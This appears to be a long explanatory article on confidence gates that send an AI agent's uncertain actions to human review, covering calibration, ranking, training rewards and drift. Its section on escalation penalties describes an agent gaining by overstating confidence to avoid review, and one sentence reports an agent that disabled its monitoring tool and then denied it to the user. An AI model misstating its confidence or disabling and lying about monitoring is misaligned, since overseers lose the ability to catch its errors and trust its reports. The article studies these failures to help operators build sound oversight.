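The running example assumes much better ranking than this. Its gate escalates a tenth of all actions, including 350 of the 500 wrong ones. That requires an AUROC of about 0.92 if the agent's doubts about right and wrong actions follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.62, a queue of the same size would contain only about 95 wrong actions. Reviewers who catch 80% of them would stop 76, and 424 would take effect, not many fewer than the 460 under random selection.

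### Stated confidence against a step count

Failing agents often keep trying until they run out of time, so an operator might predict failure by counting steps. Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with a simple statistical model that used only the number of steps the agent had taken so far. In ALFWorld, where agents had up to 50 steps, the step count was a much better predictor. With Qwen3.5-9B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.533 and the step count 0.755. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.293 and 0.768, so the agent tended to be more confident in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

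The step count separated successful runs from failed ones well because successful runs ended early. Qwen averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time on the easiest type of task, compared with 46 steps and 14% on the hardest.

Stated confidence did relatively better on 300 questions that required facts from several articles. With an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, its AUROC was 0.591 against 0.562 for the step count, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the advantage of stated confidence remained significant. Gemini's runs averaged only 2.7 steps, and the step count did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.495. Gemini answered more of the questions correctly than Qwen did, but its calibration error was twice as high, at 0.248.

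An average over all steps can also hide errors in opposite directions. On the same questions, Qwen2.5-32B understated its chance of success by 17 percentage points at the first step and overstated it by 32 points at the sixth. Its calibration error over all steps was only 0.125. Recalibrating on all steps together cut this to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. All four combinations of model and task became more overconfident as runs went on. In the last ten steps of the ALFWorld runs, stated confidence was too high by 42 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 83 points for Llama. An operator who checked only the overall figure would miss the overconfidence in the late steps, where a failing run most needs attention.

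Recalibration reduced Llama's calibration error to below 0.001 because it gave practically every step a score of about 11%, which matched the average success rate. Judged by calibration alone, this score would have looked like the best available, but its AUROC was 0.498, so it separated right actions from wrong ones no better than chance.

Lin and colleagues also asked for confidence in each action, which is closer to what a gate uses. They counted an ALFWorld action as wrong if it left the agent further from the goal, according to an expert planning program. At the first wrong action in a run, average stated confidence was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama, so a threshold of 0.80 would have let a typical first error through. No more than one in ten of the runs with a wrong action went on to succeed. Across all actions, both models stated too little confidence, but late in a run they were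 far too confident about the whole task. An operator therefore has to test the specific confidence score that the gate will use.

### Where confidence ranks well

The most favourable results come from Matsnev, who measured GPT-5.1's confidence on WebShop (a simulated online shop), ALFWorld and the copies of real websites, as well as on versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half of the requests lacked details. Each combination of prompt and benchmark covered 100 tasks. The numbers were poor as probabilities, with calibration error ranging from 0.24 to 0.66, and the model was overconfident on every benchmark.

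However, the ranking was often good. GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.90 on WebShop, depending on the prompt, and 0.85 to 0.95 on ALFWorld. Four other models had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.93 on WebShop and 0.54 to 0.90 on ALFWorld. GPT-5.1's AUROC was less consistent on the copies of real websites, ranging from 0.42 to 0.73.

An AUROC of 0.90 would substantially improve a gate. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the queue of 1,000 actions in the running example would contain about 318 of the 500 errors, and about 245 errors would still take effect after review. The last step is also a useful time to ask for the agent's confidence, because a completed WebShop run ends with the purchase, which an operator would most want to hold. But the operator would have to choose the threshold from observed outcomes, because with calibration errors this large, a stated 0.90 doesn't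 mean a 90% chance of success.

Run length may explain part of this success. On ALFWorld, a score calculated only from the number of steps reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, higher than the agent's last-step confidence with all three prompts. On WebShop, the length score reached 0.74 to 0.84, and stated confidence beat it with two of the three prompts. The WebShop results are therefore better evidence that stated confidence provides information beyond run length.

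When requests were unclear, the wording of the confidence prompt mattered. In the version of WebShop with missing details, GPT-5.1's last-step confidence had an AUROC of 0.63 with the plainest prompt and 0.89 when the agent first had to rate how incomplete the request was. The second prompt gave the highest AUROC for all five models, but the other four reached only 0.58 to 0.76. These figures are imprecise because few runs succeeded in this version.

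A good AUROC may also reflect the difficulty of tasks more than the quality of the agent's work. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small model's confidence at each step predicted outcomes at close to chance until the researchers trained the model on the results of its runs. After training, its confidence could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was worse at separating failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. A gate that used this confidence would escalate difficult refunds, including those the agent handled correctly, and might miss a mistake on an easy one.

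### Results from newer models

Newer models don't necessarily give better estimates. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, and the open model Qwen-3.8 27B rated about 2,100 finished runs by other models. The runs covered programming, office workflows and long tasks requiring specialised skills, and the researchers favoured harder problems. When asked directly for a probability, the two raters had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.66 and a calibration error of 0.18 to 0.58. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance on the office workflows. Because the raters judged other models' work, these results apply more directly to a separate checking model than to an agent that rates itself.

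Other methods also did poorly at separating successes from failures. Ten repeated true-or-false judgments from Qwen gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. A score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.47 on the programming tasks, even though its calibration error was only 0.10. The calibration error was low because the scores clustered around an average of 0.69, close to the 73% success rate, whether or not the agent succeeded.

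King and colleagues improved calibration by breaking up the question. A model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, for example that the bug is gone and that the patch introduced no new defects. It finds evidence for each claim in the record of the run, estimates each claim's probability separately, and multiplies the probabilities. With Qwen, this cut the calibration error to between 0.09 and 0.13 and cost four to seven cents per estimate. The AUROC was 0.57 to 0.65, no better overall than asking directly, and on the programming tasks it fell from 0.66 to 0.57.

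Better calibration still helps an operator who compares the raw confidence estimate with a threshold calculated from costs. The researchers scored each method's decisions to accept or reject runs across a range of thresholds, with heavy penalties for accepting failed runs at high confidence. Direct estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol scored below zero on all three sets of tasks, so rejecting every run would have been better. Breaking the question into parts raised all three scores above zero.

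For the leading models of autumn 2026, figures are available on a related habit, guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions that they may decline to answer. When a model fails to answer correctly, it has either given a wrong answer or declined, and what the company calls the hallucination rate is the share of these failures that are wrong answers. The most accurate model in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is Claude Fable 5.2, which answers 79% of the questions correctly, but the lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that less guessing also contributed to Argon's gains on its overall index, where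 Argon matched the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

A model declining a question is similar to an agent escalating an action for review. If Gemini 4 Argon's refusals were the only gate, 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly would lead to errors that no one reviewed. A low rate doesn't show good judgment by itself, because a model can achieve it by declining too often. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The rate also leaves out questions that a model declined but would have answered correctly, which in a gate would be unnecessary reviews.

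## Why is the stated confidence wrong, and can it be corrected?

Stated confidence is often wrong because developers train language models to answer correctly but seldom to report how likely they are to be correct. In small models, rewarding accurate confidence during training has removed much of the error in stated confidence, with little loss in the accuracy of the answers. The correction is weaker on unfamiliar kinds of question, and it has improved calibration more than discrimination, which is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

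### Rewards that favour guessing

A language model first learns by predicting a large body of text, and at this stage its probabilities tend to be well calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this training penalises misjudged probabilities. If the model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, adjusting them would reduce the penalty. Later training, which turns the model into an assistant, can make its probabilities less well calibrated.

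Much of the later training and testing gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt. Kalai and colleagues prove that admitting doubt is never the best response under such grading. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for it, including SWE-bench, which tests models on software repairs.

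One proposal is to tell the model how confident it must be to answer, and to set the penalty for errors to match. If the target is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 9 points at a target of 0.9. At that target, a model with a 95% chance of being right gains 0.5 points on average by answering, and one with an 80% chance loses 1 point. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) builds the same idea into training, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected reward when confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). If λ is zero, as in ordinary training, answering always raises it.

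These incentives explain guessing, but a reward for right answers does not depend on stated confidence, so it does nothing to keep that confidence accurate. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from many of them. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 40% to 63%. Afterwards, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, as happens when a model states nearly 100% for every answer. The calibration error had been 0.53 before training, and it fell because accuracy rose, not because the model became more cautious. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, training raised the error from 0.40 to 0.46.

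However, incentives don't fully determine behaviour. According to *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), models sought help even when doing so was certain to lower their score. Not every model is overconfident, either. Of the eight models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini underestimated their accuracy on most types of case.

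### Preference training

Many developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence. They duplicated an answer, then added a random confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, even when people had rejected the answer.

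Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. On common-sense questions, stated confidence was spread across the scale before training and clustered near the top afterwards.

Part of this bias may come from the human raters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model scored plain statements 4.03 on average, statements expressing certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters also marked down hedging, but they did not favour expressions of certainty. A model trained on such ratings can learn to leave out "I think" without learning when it is likely to be wrong.

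Studies disagree on whether preference training improves the calibration of the numerical confidence that models state. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research from 2023 in which preference training made stated confidence better calibrated but token probabilities less so. Leng and colleagues found that it made stated confidence less well calibrated in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. An operator therefore can't infer the direction of a model's error from its having had preference training.

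Leng and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to retrain the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Compared with ordinary preference training, this cut one model's calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of models' excess confidence to a small set of internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Altering only ten of them greatly improved calibration. The models had already undergone post-training, which may have created or strengthened these components, but the experiment did not test this.

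### Commitment to an answer

A model usually states its confidence after choosing an answer or action, and the choice itself may raise the estimate. Damani and colleagues say the token probabilities of their model's final answers were too high because the model settles on an answer while reasoning, which makes the words highly predictable by the time it writes them. These probabilities had a calibration error of 0.36, yet their AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of any method on those questions. Choosing an answer first may therefore inflate confidence while largely preserving how well it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

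This explanation is plausible but not well tested. In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, one estimate rose sharply once the estimator saw a finished patch, even though a separate agent had written it. A plausible-looking result can therefore raise confidence even when the estimator has no prior commitment to it.

Asking a model to examine its doubts before stating its confidence helps only slightly. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, this cut the calibration error of the ordinarily trained model from 0.37 to 0.34.

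### Penalties for escalation

An agent behind a confidence gate escalates by stating low confidence. If an operator penalises escalation during training because the agent asks for help too often, the training also penalises low stated confidence.

Suppose the gate's threshold is 0.80, and the agent gains 1 point for a right action, loses 4 for a wrong one, and scores 0 for escalating. Acting alone has a positive expected score only when the agent's chance of being right is above 80%, so it gains nothing by misstating its confidence. Now suppose the agent loses 1 point for each escalation. If it has a 70% chance of being right and reports 0.70, the action is escalated and it loses 1 point. If it reports 0.80, the action goes through and it loses an average of only 0.5 points (0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5). Overstating confidence now improves the agent's expected score for every action with a chance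 of success between 60% and 80%. An operator could accidentally create the same incentive by rewarding the agent for the number of cases it closes without help.

The case for this effect rests on incentives, not on an experiment that observed it. The nearest evidence is in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which describes training that rewards agents for asking useful questions. Its designers added a condition to the reward to prevent agents from learning never to ask. This shows that they took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that any agent inflated its stated confidence.

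### From steps to the whole task

Even if the confidence at every step is correct, multiplying the numbers can give the wrong confidence for the task. Lin and colleagues prove this with an example in which one coin flip decides both steps of a task, and both must succeed. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each, and the product is 0.25. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, even though the step confidences are the same in both cases.

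The example assumes that a failed step cannot be repaired, so a single failure ruins the task. But agents that retry a failed search or correct an earlier mistake can still complete the task.

Under the assumption, the exact chance that two steps both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of success at each step and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Suppose an agent finds the right order 90% of the time and reads the tracking record correctly 90% of the time. If the two are independent, it does both 81% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 85.5%, and if the steps always fail together, it is 90%. If they never fail together, it is 80%.

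The gap can become much larger over many steps. If each of fifty steps succeeds 98% of the time, the chance of completing the task is 36% when the steps are independent and 98% when they all succeed or fail together. The correct figure is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Those chances are harder to estimate because fewer runs remain free of errors as the task goes on.

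In ALFWorld, the simulated household, Lin and colleagues found that steps were more likely to succeed after earlier successes, so multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated the chance of an error-free run. This dependence therefore can't explain why agents overestimate their chances on whole tasks. The stated confidence figures must themselves be wrong or vary together in misleading ways. Lin and colleagues suggest that, for an operator with enough completed runs, it may be better to calibrate confidence in the whole task directly than to build it up from the steps.

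### Recalibration on held-out outcomes

The simplest correction is to recalibrate the agent's stated confidence using cases with known outcomes that the operator has set aside for this purpose. The coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues showed that this can almost eliminate calibration error without improving discrimination.

A classifier trained on past outcomes can also improve the ranking, because it uses the question and the answer instead of only the stated number. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as such a classifier. It separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the ordinarily trained model's stated confidence did, but it lost much of this advantage on unfamiliar kinds of question. It also requires training and running a second large model.

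### How the Brier score rewards honesty

Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence accurately. This requires a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability that its answer is right. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

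Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest report has the lowest average penalty. If the true chance is *p* and the agent states *q*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The agent's statement affects only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*.

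The penalty must square the difference between confidence and outcome. If it used the absolute difference, an agent that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.70 but only 0.30 for stating 1.00, so exaggeration would lower its penalty.

Even a proper scoring rule can fail to encourage honest confidence when another part of the reward depends on the stated number. If the gate is at 0.90, an agent with a 70% chance of being right adds 0.04 to its average Brier penalty by stating 0.90 instead of 0.70. The agent therefore gains by overstating its confidence if escalation carries a penalty of more than 0.04.

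The Brier score also can't be the whole reward, because a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore give one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², where *p* is the chance that its answer is right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average and a deliberately wrong one earns nothing, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

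The logarithmic score is a proper rule, but it doesn't work in this combination because its penalty has no upper limit. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the average penalty for reporting confidence honestly is 0.69, more than the 0.5 points the model can expect for accuracy, so the model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

### Training with a calibration reward

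Damani and colleagues used the combined reward to train the same model on the same questions. The table compares the results on questions like those used in training and on six other sets.

| | Calibration error, similar questions | AUROC, similar questions | Calibration error, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
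| Ordinary training plus classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on similar questions was 62%, compared with 63% after ordinary training. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from the extra text in which the model discussed its doubts. When the researchers told the trained model to skip that discussion, its calibration error was still only 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

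The gain in discrimination was useful but modest. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, if the agent in the running example had an AUROC of 0.69, its queue of 1,000 actions would contain about 130 of the 500 wrong ones, compared with the 350 assumed in the example.

Results on mathematics were less one-sided. The calibration reward cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10, matching the classifier, but the classifier had a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). Giving the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before this training raised its AUROC to 0.78 as well, but its accuracy on other kinds of question was 44%, compared with 51% without the examples.

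Calibration on unfamiliar questions was still poor in absolute terms, with an average gap of 21 percentage points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so its confidence levels added up to more than 100%.

### Training on the outcome of the task

Damani and colleagues' reward scores one answer at a time. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* extends the idea to tasks with many steps. At each step, the agent states its estimate of the chance that the whole task will succeed. When the run ends, the reward compares each estimate with the outcome, using the Brier score by default. This avoids multiplying step confidences together, and a mistake that the agent later fixes does not count as a failure because only the final result matters.

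In the first experiment, the researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs, without letting it act. They then measured how well its confidence at each step predicted the outcomes of new recorded runs.

| | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC of step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
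| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Training raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, but the agent's confidence beat a prediction based on step number and output length only in WebShop. After the researchers removed the influence of these two factors, the AUROC was 0.63 in ALFWorld, 0.68 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop. The agent had therefore learned something beyond these factors, most clearly in WebShop.

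The form of the reward mattered little for ranking. In WebShop, six forms, including the plain difference that encourages exaggeration, gave AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88. The forms may still differ in calibration.

In the second experiment, the agent learned from its own live runs in ALFWorld. Four versions of the reward cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the share of tasks the agent completed. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that it usually failed. Its average stated confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. The lower error is therefore little evidence of whether the agent could tell successful runs from failed ones.

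Better evidence comes from the first three steps of each run. Among the 10% of these steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, depending on the reward. High confidence was informative, since the agent completed about 20% of its tasks overall, but at least a third of these most confident steps still came from failed runs. The improvement also came mainly from recognising difficult tasks.

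The largest model in these outcome-based tests had 14 billion parameters, and its AUROC in live ALFWorld runs rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. The environments were all text-based simulations, and live training in WebShop was inconclusive because too few runs succeeded. Damani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on questions rather than actions. Neither set of results shows how well the training would work on a leading commercial model that handles real refunds. An operator who can't retrain the model has to rely on recalibration or a separate classifier, and needs new outcome data when the work changes.

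Any self-report also depends on the agent's honesty. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that removed a monitoring tool and then told the user it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

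## What happens to the gate when the work changes?

When an agent's work changes, its accuracy usually falls further than its confidence. A gate with a fixed threshold then lets more errors through, and the number of escalations may barely change. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it now handles.

### Kinds of change

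The table lists four kinds of change that the refund agent could meet, with their typical effects.

| Change | Example | Calibration | Ranking | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sorts of request | Customers start asking about gift cards | Usually overconfident | Often worse, sometimes lost | Lets more errors through |
| More hard cases | Disputed deliveries double in December | Off by a predictable amount | Can stay the same | Must move by a predictable amount |
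| Altered tools, data or rules | A carrier changes its tracking records | Overconfident, since the agent sees nothing wrong | Worse, since new errors resemble right actions | May not separate the new errors at any level |
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model | Can shift either way | Can change or collapse | The old number may mean something else |

Text written to mislead the agent can also raise its confidence in a wrong action, which defeats calibration, ranking and the threshold together.

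A larger share of hard cases is the easiest change to correct. Suppose that confidence is distributed as before among right actions and among wrong ones, and only their proportions have changed. The ranking is then unaffected, and the odds that an action is right change by the same factor at every level of confidence:

new odds = old odds × (new overall odds of being right ÷ old overall odds).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same correction as a shift in log-odds. In the running example, the agent is right on 95% of its actions, or 19 to 1. If the number of wrong actions doubles to 1,000, the overall odds drop to 9 to 1. An action with a calibrated confidence of 0.93 now has an 86% chance of being right, and an operator who wants to escalate every action whose true chance is below 95% has to raise the threshold to about 0.976.

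In this case, the growing queue is a warning sign. The gate still escalates 70% of the wrong actions and about 7% of the right ones, so escalations rise from 1,000 to about 1,316 as silent errors double from 150 to 300. Other changes can leave the queue's length unchanged.

### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which showed that calibration gets worse when inputs differ from the training data, even where accuracy partly holds. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) found the same weakness in more recent image classifiers by testing them on unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories, such as a new breed of dog. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on three of the four datasets, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four.

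In language models, the gap is smaller but still large enough to disrupt a gate. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models (language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each option in a list) on the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points and confidence by 1.8.

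The researchers then set each model's threshold so that 95% of the accepted English answers were right, and used the same threshold in the other languages. In Tamil, only 90% of the accepted answers were right, though coverage was just slightly lower than in English, at 80% instead of 85%. Out of every 1,000 questions, accepted errors rose from about 43 in English to 80 in Tamil, and escalations rose from 150 to 200.

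The gap varied by task. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so the drop in confidence reflected the loss of accuracy. On safety questions in Swahili, accuracy fell by 11.6 points more than confidence did.

An operator who tests a gate on machine-translated questions may miss much of this loss. Du and colleagues gave the models human and machine translations of the same questions, and the models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. On one reading test in Tamil, the drop from English was 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 points with machine translations.

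Even ordinary typing errors can make a gate miss its accuracy target. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Li (2026) altered voice-assistant commands by adding typing errors, swapping words, and removing accents and punctuation. Laya, a small open decision model fine-tuned on clean Portuguese commands, fell from 97.3% accuracy to 93.9% on the altered text. Brom and Li had also set 1,000 thresholds, each from its own sample of clean text, that were meant to keep accepted answers at least 95% correct. Nearly all of them met that target on clean text, but almost none did on the altered text.

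In the language tests, ranking got only slightly worse, with AUROC falling from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil. Harder questions can reduce AUROC much more. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, studied a gate that searches medical documents when a model's confidence is low. For Qwen2.5-32B, AUROC was 0.78 on questions from a US medical licensing exam and 0.506 on specialist questions. The model answered only 15% of the specialist questions correctly, when guessing would have given 10%, so it had little knowledge for its confidence to reflect.

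Larger, newer models answered more questions correctly but had a similar problem. Qwen3.7-Plus answered 94.5% of the exam questions and 57.5% of the specialist ones correctly, and the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.87 on the exam questions to 0.61 on the specialist ones. The 0.87 is imprecise because the model made only 11 errors on the 200 exam questions, but an AUROC of 0.61 is too low for a useful gate.

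### Silent drift in the running example

Suppose a carrier starts leaving parcels at collection points, and its tracking records stop showing them as delivered. The agent still reads the records the same way and with the same confidence. Each month it now grants 450 refund requests that it would previously have refused, for parcels that have arrived. For simplicity, assume its confidence is above the threshold for all of these requests.

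| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong actions in the queue | 350 | 350 |
| Wrong actions that reviewers stop | 280 | 280 |
| Silent errors | 150 | 600 |
| Wrong actions carried out | 220 | 670 |

The escalation rate is still 10%, and the reviewers stop as many errors as before. But the error rate among auto-approved actions has risen from 1.7% to 6.7%, and the gate now escalates 37% of the wrong actions, down from 70%. At $84 each, the extra refunds cost the shop $37,800 a month. The accounts may eventually show the increase, but customers who receive money by mistake have little reason to report it.

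The example is deliberately extreme, because real changes often move the escalation rate a little, though the movement can be easy to overlook. If Tamil questions grew from none to a tenth of the traffic in the tests by Du and colleagues, the overall escalation rate would rise only from 15% to 15.5%. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a gate with such errors as failing silently, since no program crashes. In one group of Laya's answers, the average confidence was 0.95 but only 72.2% were right.

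### The selective-labels problem

The drift stays hidden because reviewers see only the escalated actions. This is an example of the selective-labels problem. The gate's decisions determine which outcomes people check, so the operator learns least about the actions the agent was most confident in. The error rate among escalated actions can't be used to estimate the error rate among the rest, because it is 35% both before and after the change.

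A gate that learns from its reviewers can make the problem worse. Suppose actions at a confidence of 0.85 are right 80% of the time and ought to be escalated, but the first ten that reviewers check all happen to be right, as would happen about one time in ten. If the gate responds by approving such actions without review, it receives no further outcomes that could correct the mistake.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, designed an algorithm to avoid this trap. For each level of confidence, it uses the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the reviewed cases. When few cases have been reviewed, this estimate is low, so the gate keeps escalating until it has enough evidence. The algorithm also accounts for how many cases are already waiting for review.

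Saketos and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right and that the accuracy at each level of confidence never changes. If accuracy fell at a level that the gate no longer escalates, the drop would go unnoticed because reviewers don't see those actions. To detect it, an operator has to check some of them anyway, for example through random audits.

### Does recalibration carry over?

Recalibration can carry over between similar tasks but may fail badly between different ones. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple statistical model to predict an agent's success from its token probabilities throughout a run. The table compares models trained on one set of tasks and used on another with models trained on the second set.

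| Trained on | Used on | Calibration error | Error if trained directly | AUROC | AUROC if trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | Questions that combine several facts | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| Short factual questions | Graduate-level science | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| Multiple-choice exams | Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
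| Seven sets together | GAIA, a test for AI assistants | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the transferred scores ranked the runs as well as scores fitted to that test, but their values were far too inaccurate to compare with a threshold based on costs. An operator could correct them using labelled cases from the new work. Training on seven varied sets gave good calibration on GAIA without any such cases, though the ranking was somewhat worse.

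Corrections also carry over imperfectly between languages. Du and colleagues found that a correction fitted in English left the models underconfident by 2.1 points in other languages. Fitting a separate correction for each language, with 500 labelled questions, cut the calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. A different method did better in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Its error after a change of language was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities, though its statistical guarantee does not cover such a change.

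An old threshold can fail in a new setting even if the model is well calibrated there. Jev, a commercial decision model that Brom and Li tested, had a calibration error of at most 0.03 in each of 52 language versions of the voice-assistant commands. Yet a threshold set in US English to keep at least 95% of accepted answers right met that target in only 8 of the other 51 versions. In English, 96.2% of accepted answers were right, so a drop of more than 1.2 points was enough to miss the target. Because the gate accepted over 99% of English commands, whether another version met the target depended almost entirely on that margin.

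Changing the threshold can restore accuracy but may leave people with much more work. Du and colleagues found that returning to 95% accuracy in Tamil reduced coverage to 60%, because the models' confidence was also worse at ranking answers in that language. She and colleagues tried several corrections on the specialist medical questions, but the best AUROC they achieved was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance level.

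### New models and new scores

A model update can change the scores even when the work stays the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared successive versions of language models that score research proposals. They distinguish three failures, each with its own remedy:

- If all scores move up or down together, the operator can recalibrate them.
- If the order of cases changes, the operator has to score old cases again, because no conversion of the old scores can recover the new order.
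- If the scores bunch together, the operator should not use the new version for that task.

Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly raised the scores. Mistral-Small 3.2, by contrast, gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each one. A gate using that score would have either approved nearly every proposal or escalated nearly every one. Zhang and Yang identified the type of failure with about 200 test calls. Their study covers models that judge other work, so it applies most directly to gates with a separate checking model.

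An update that raises a model's average accuracy can also make it fail on cases it used to get right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined updates to small open models. On one set of short programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analysed, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those. The new model's confidence was most useful for spotting such failures in multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. In harder mathematics and programming, comparing the two versions' probabilities more often added useful information.

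Replacing the agent can also make a separate program that predicts its success less accurate. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, trained such predictors on some coding agents and applied them to others. The predictors didn't fail in general, but two errors persisted through repeated checks. They overstated GPT-5 mini's chance of success by about 14 points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11. Operators therefore can't assume a predictor that works for most agents will work for a new one.

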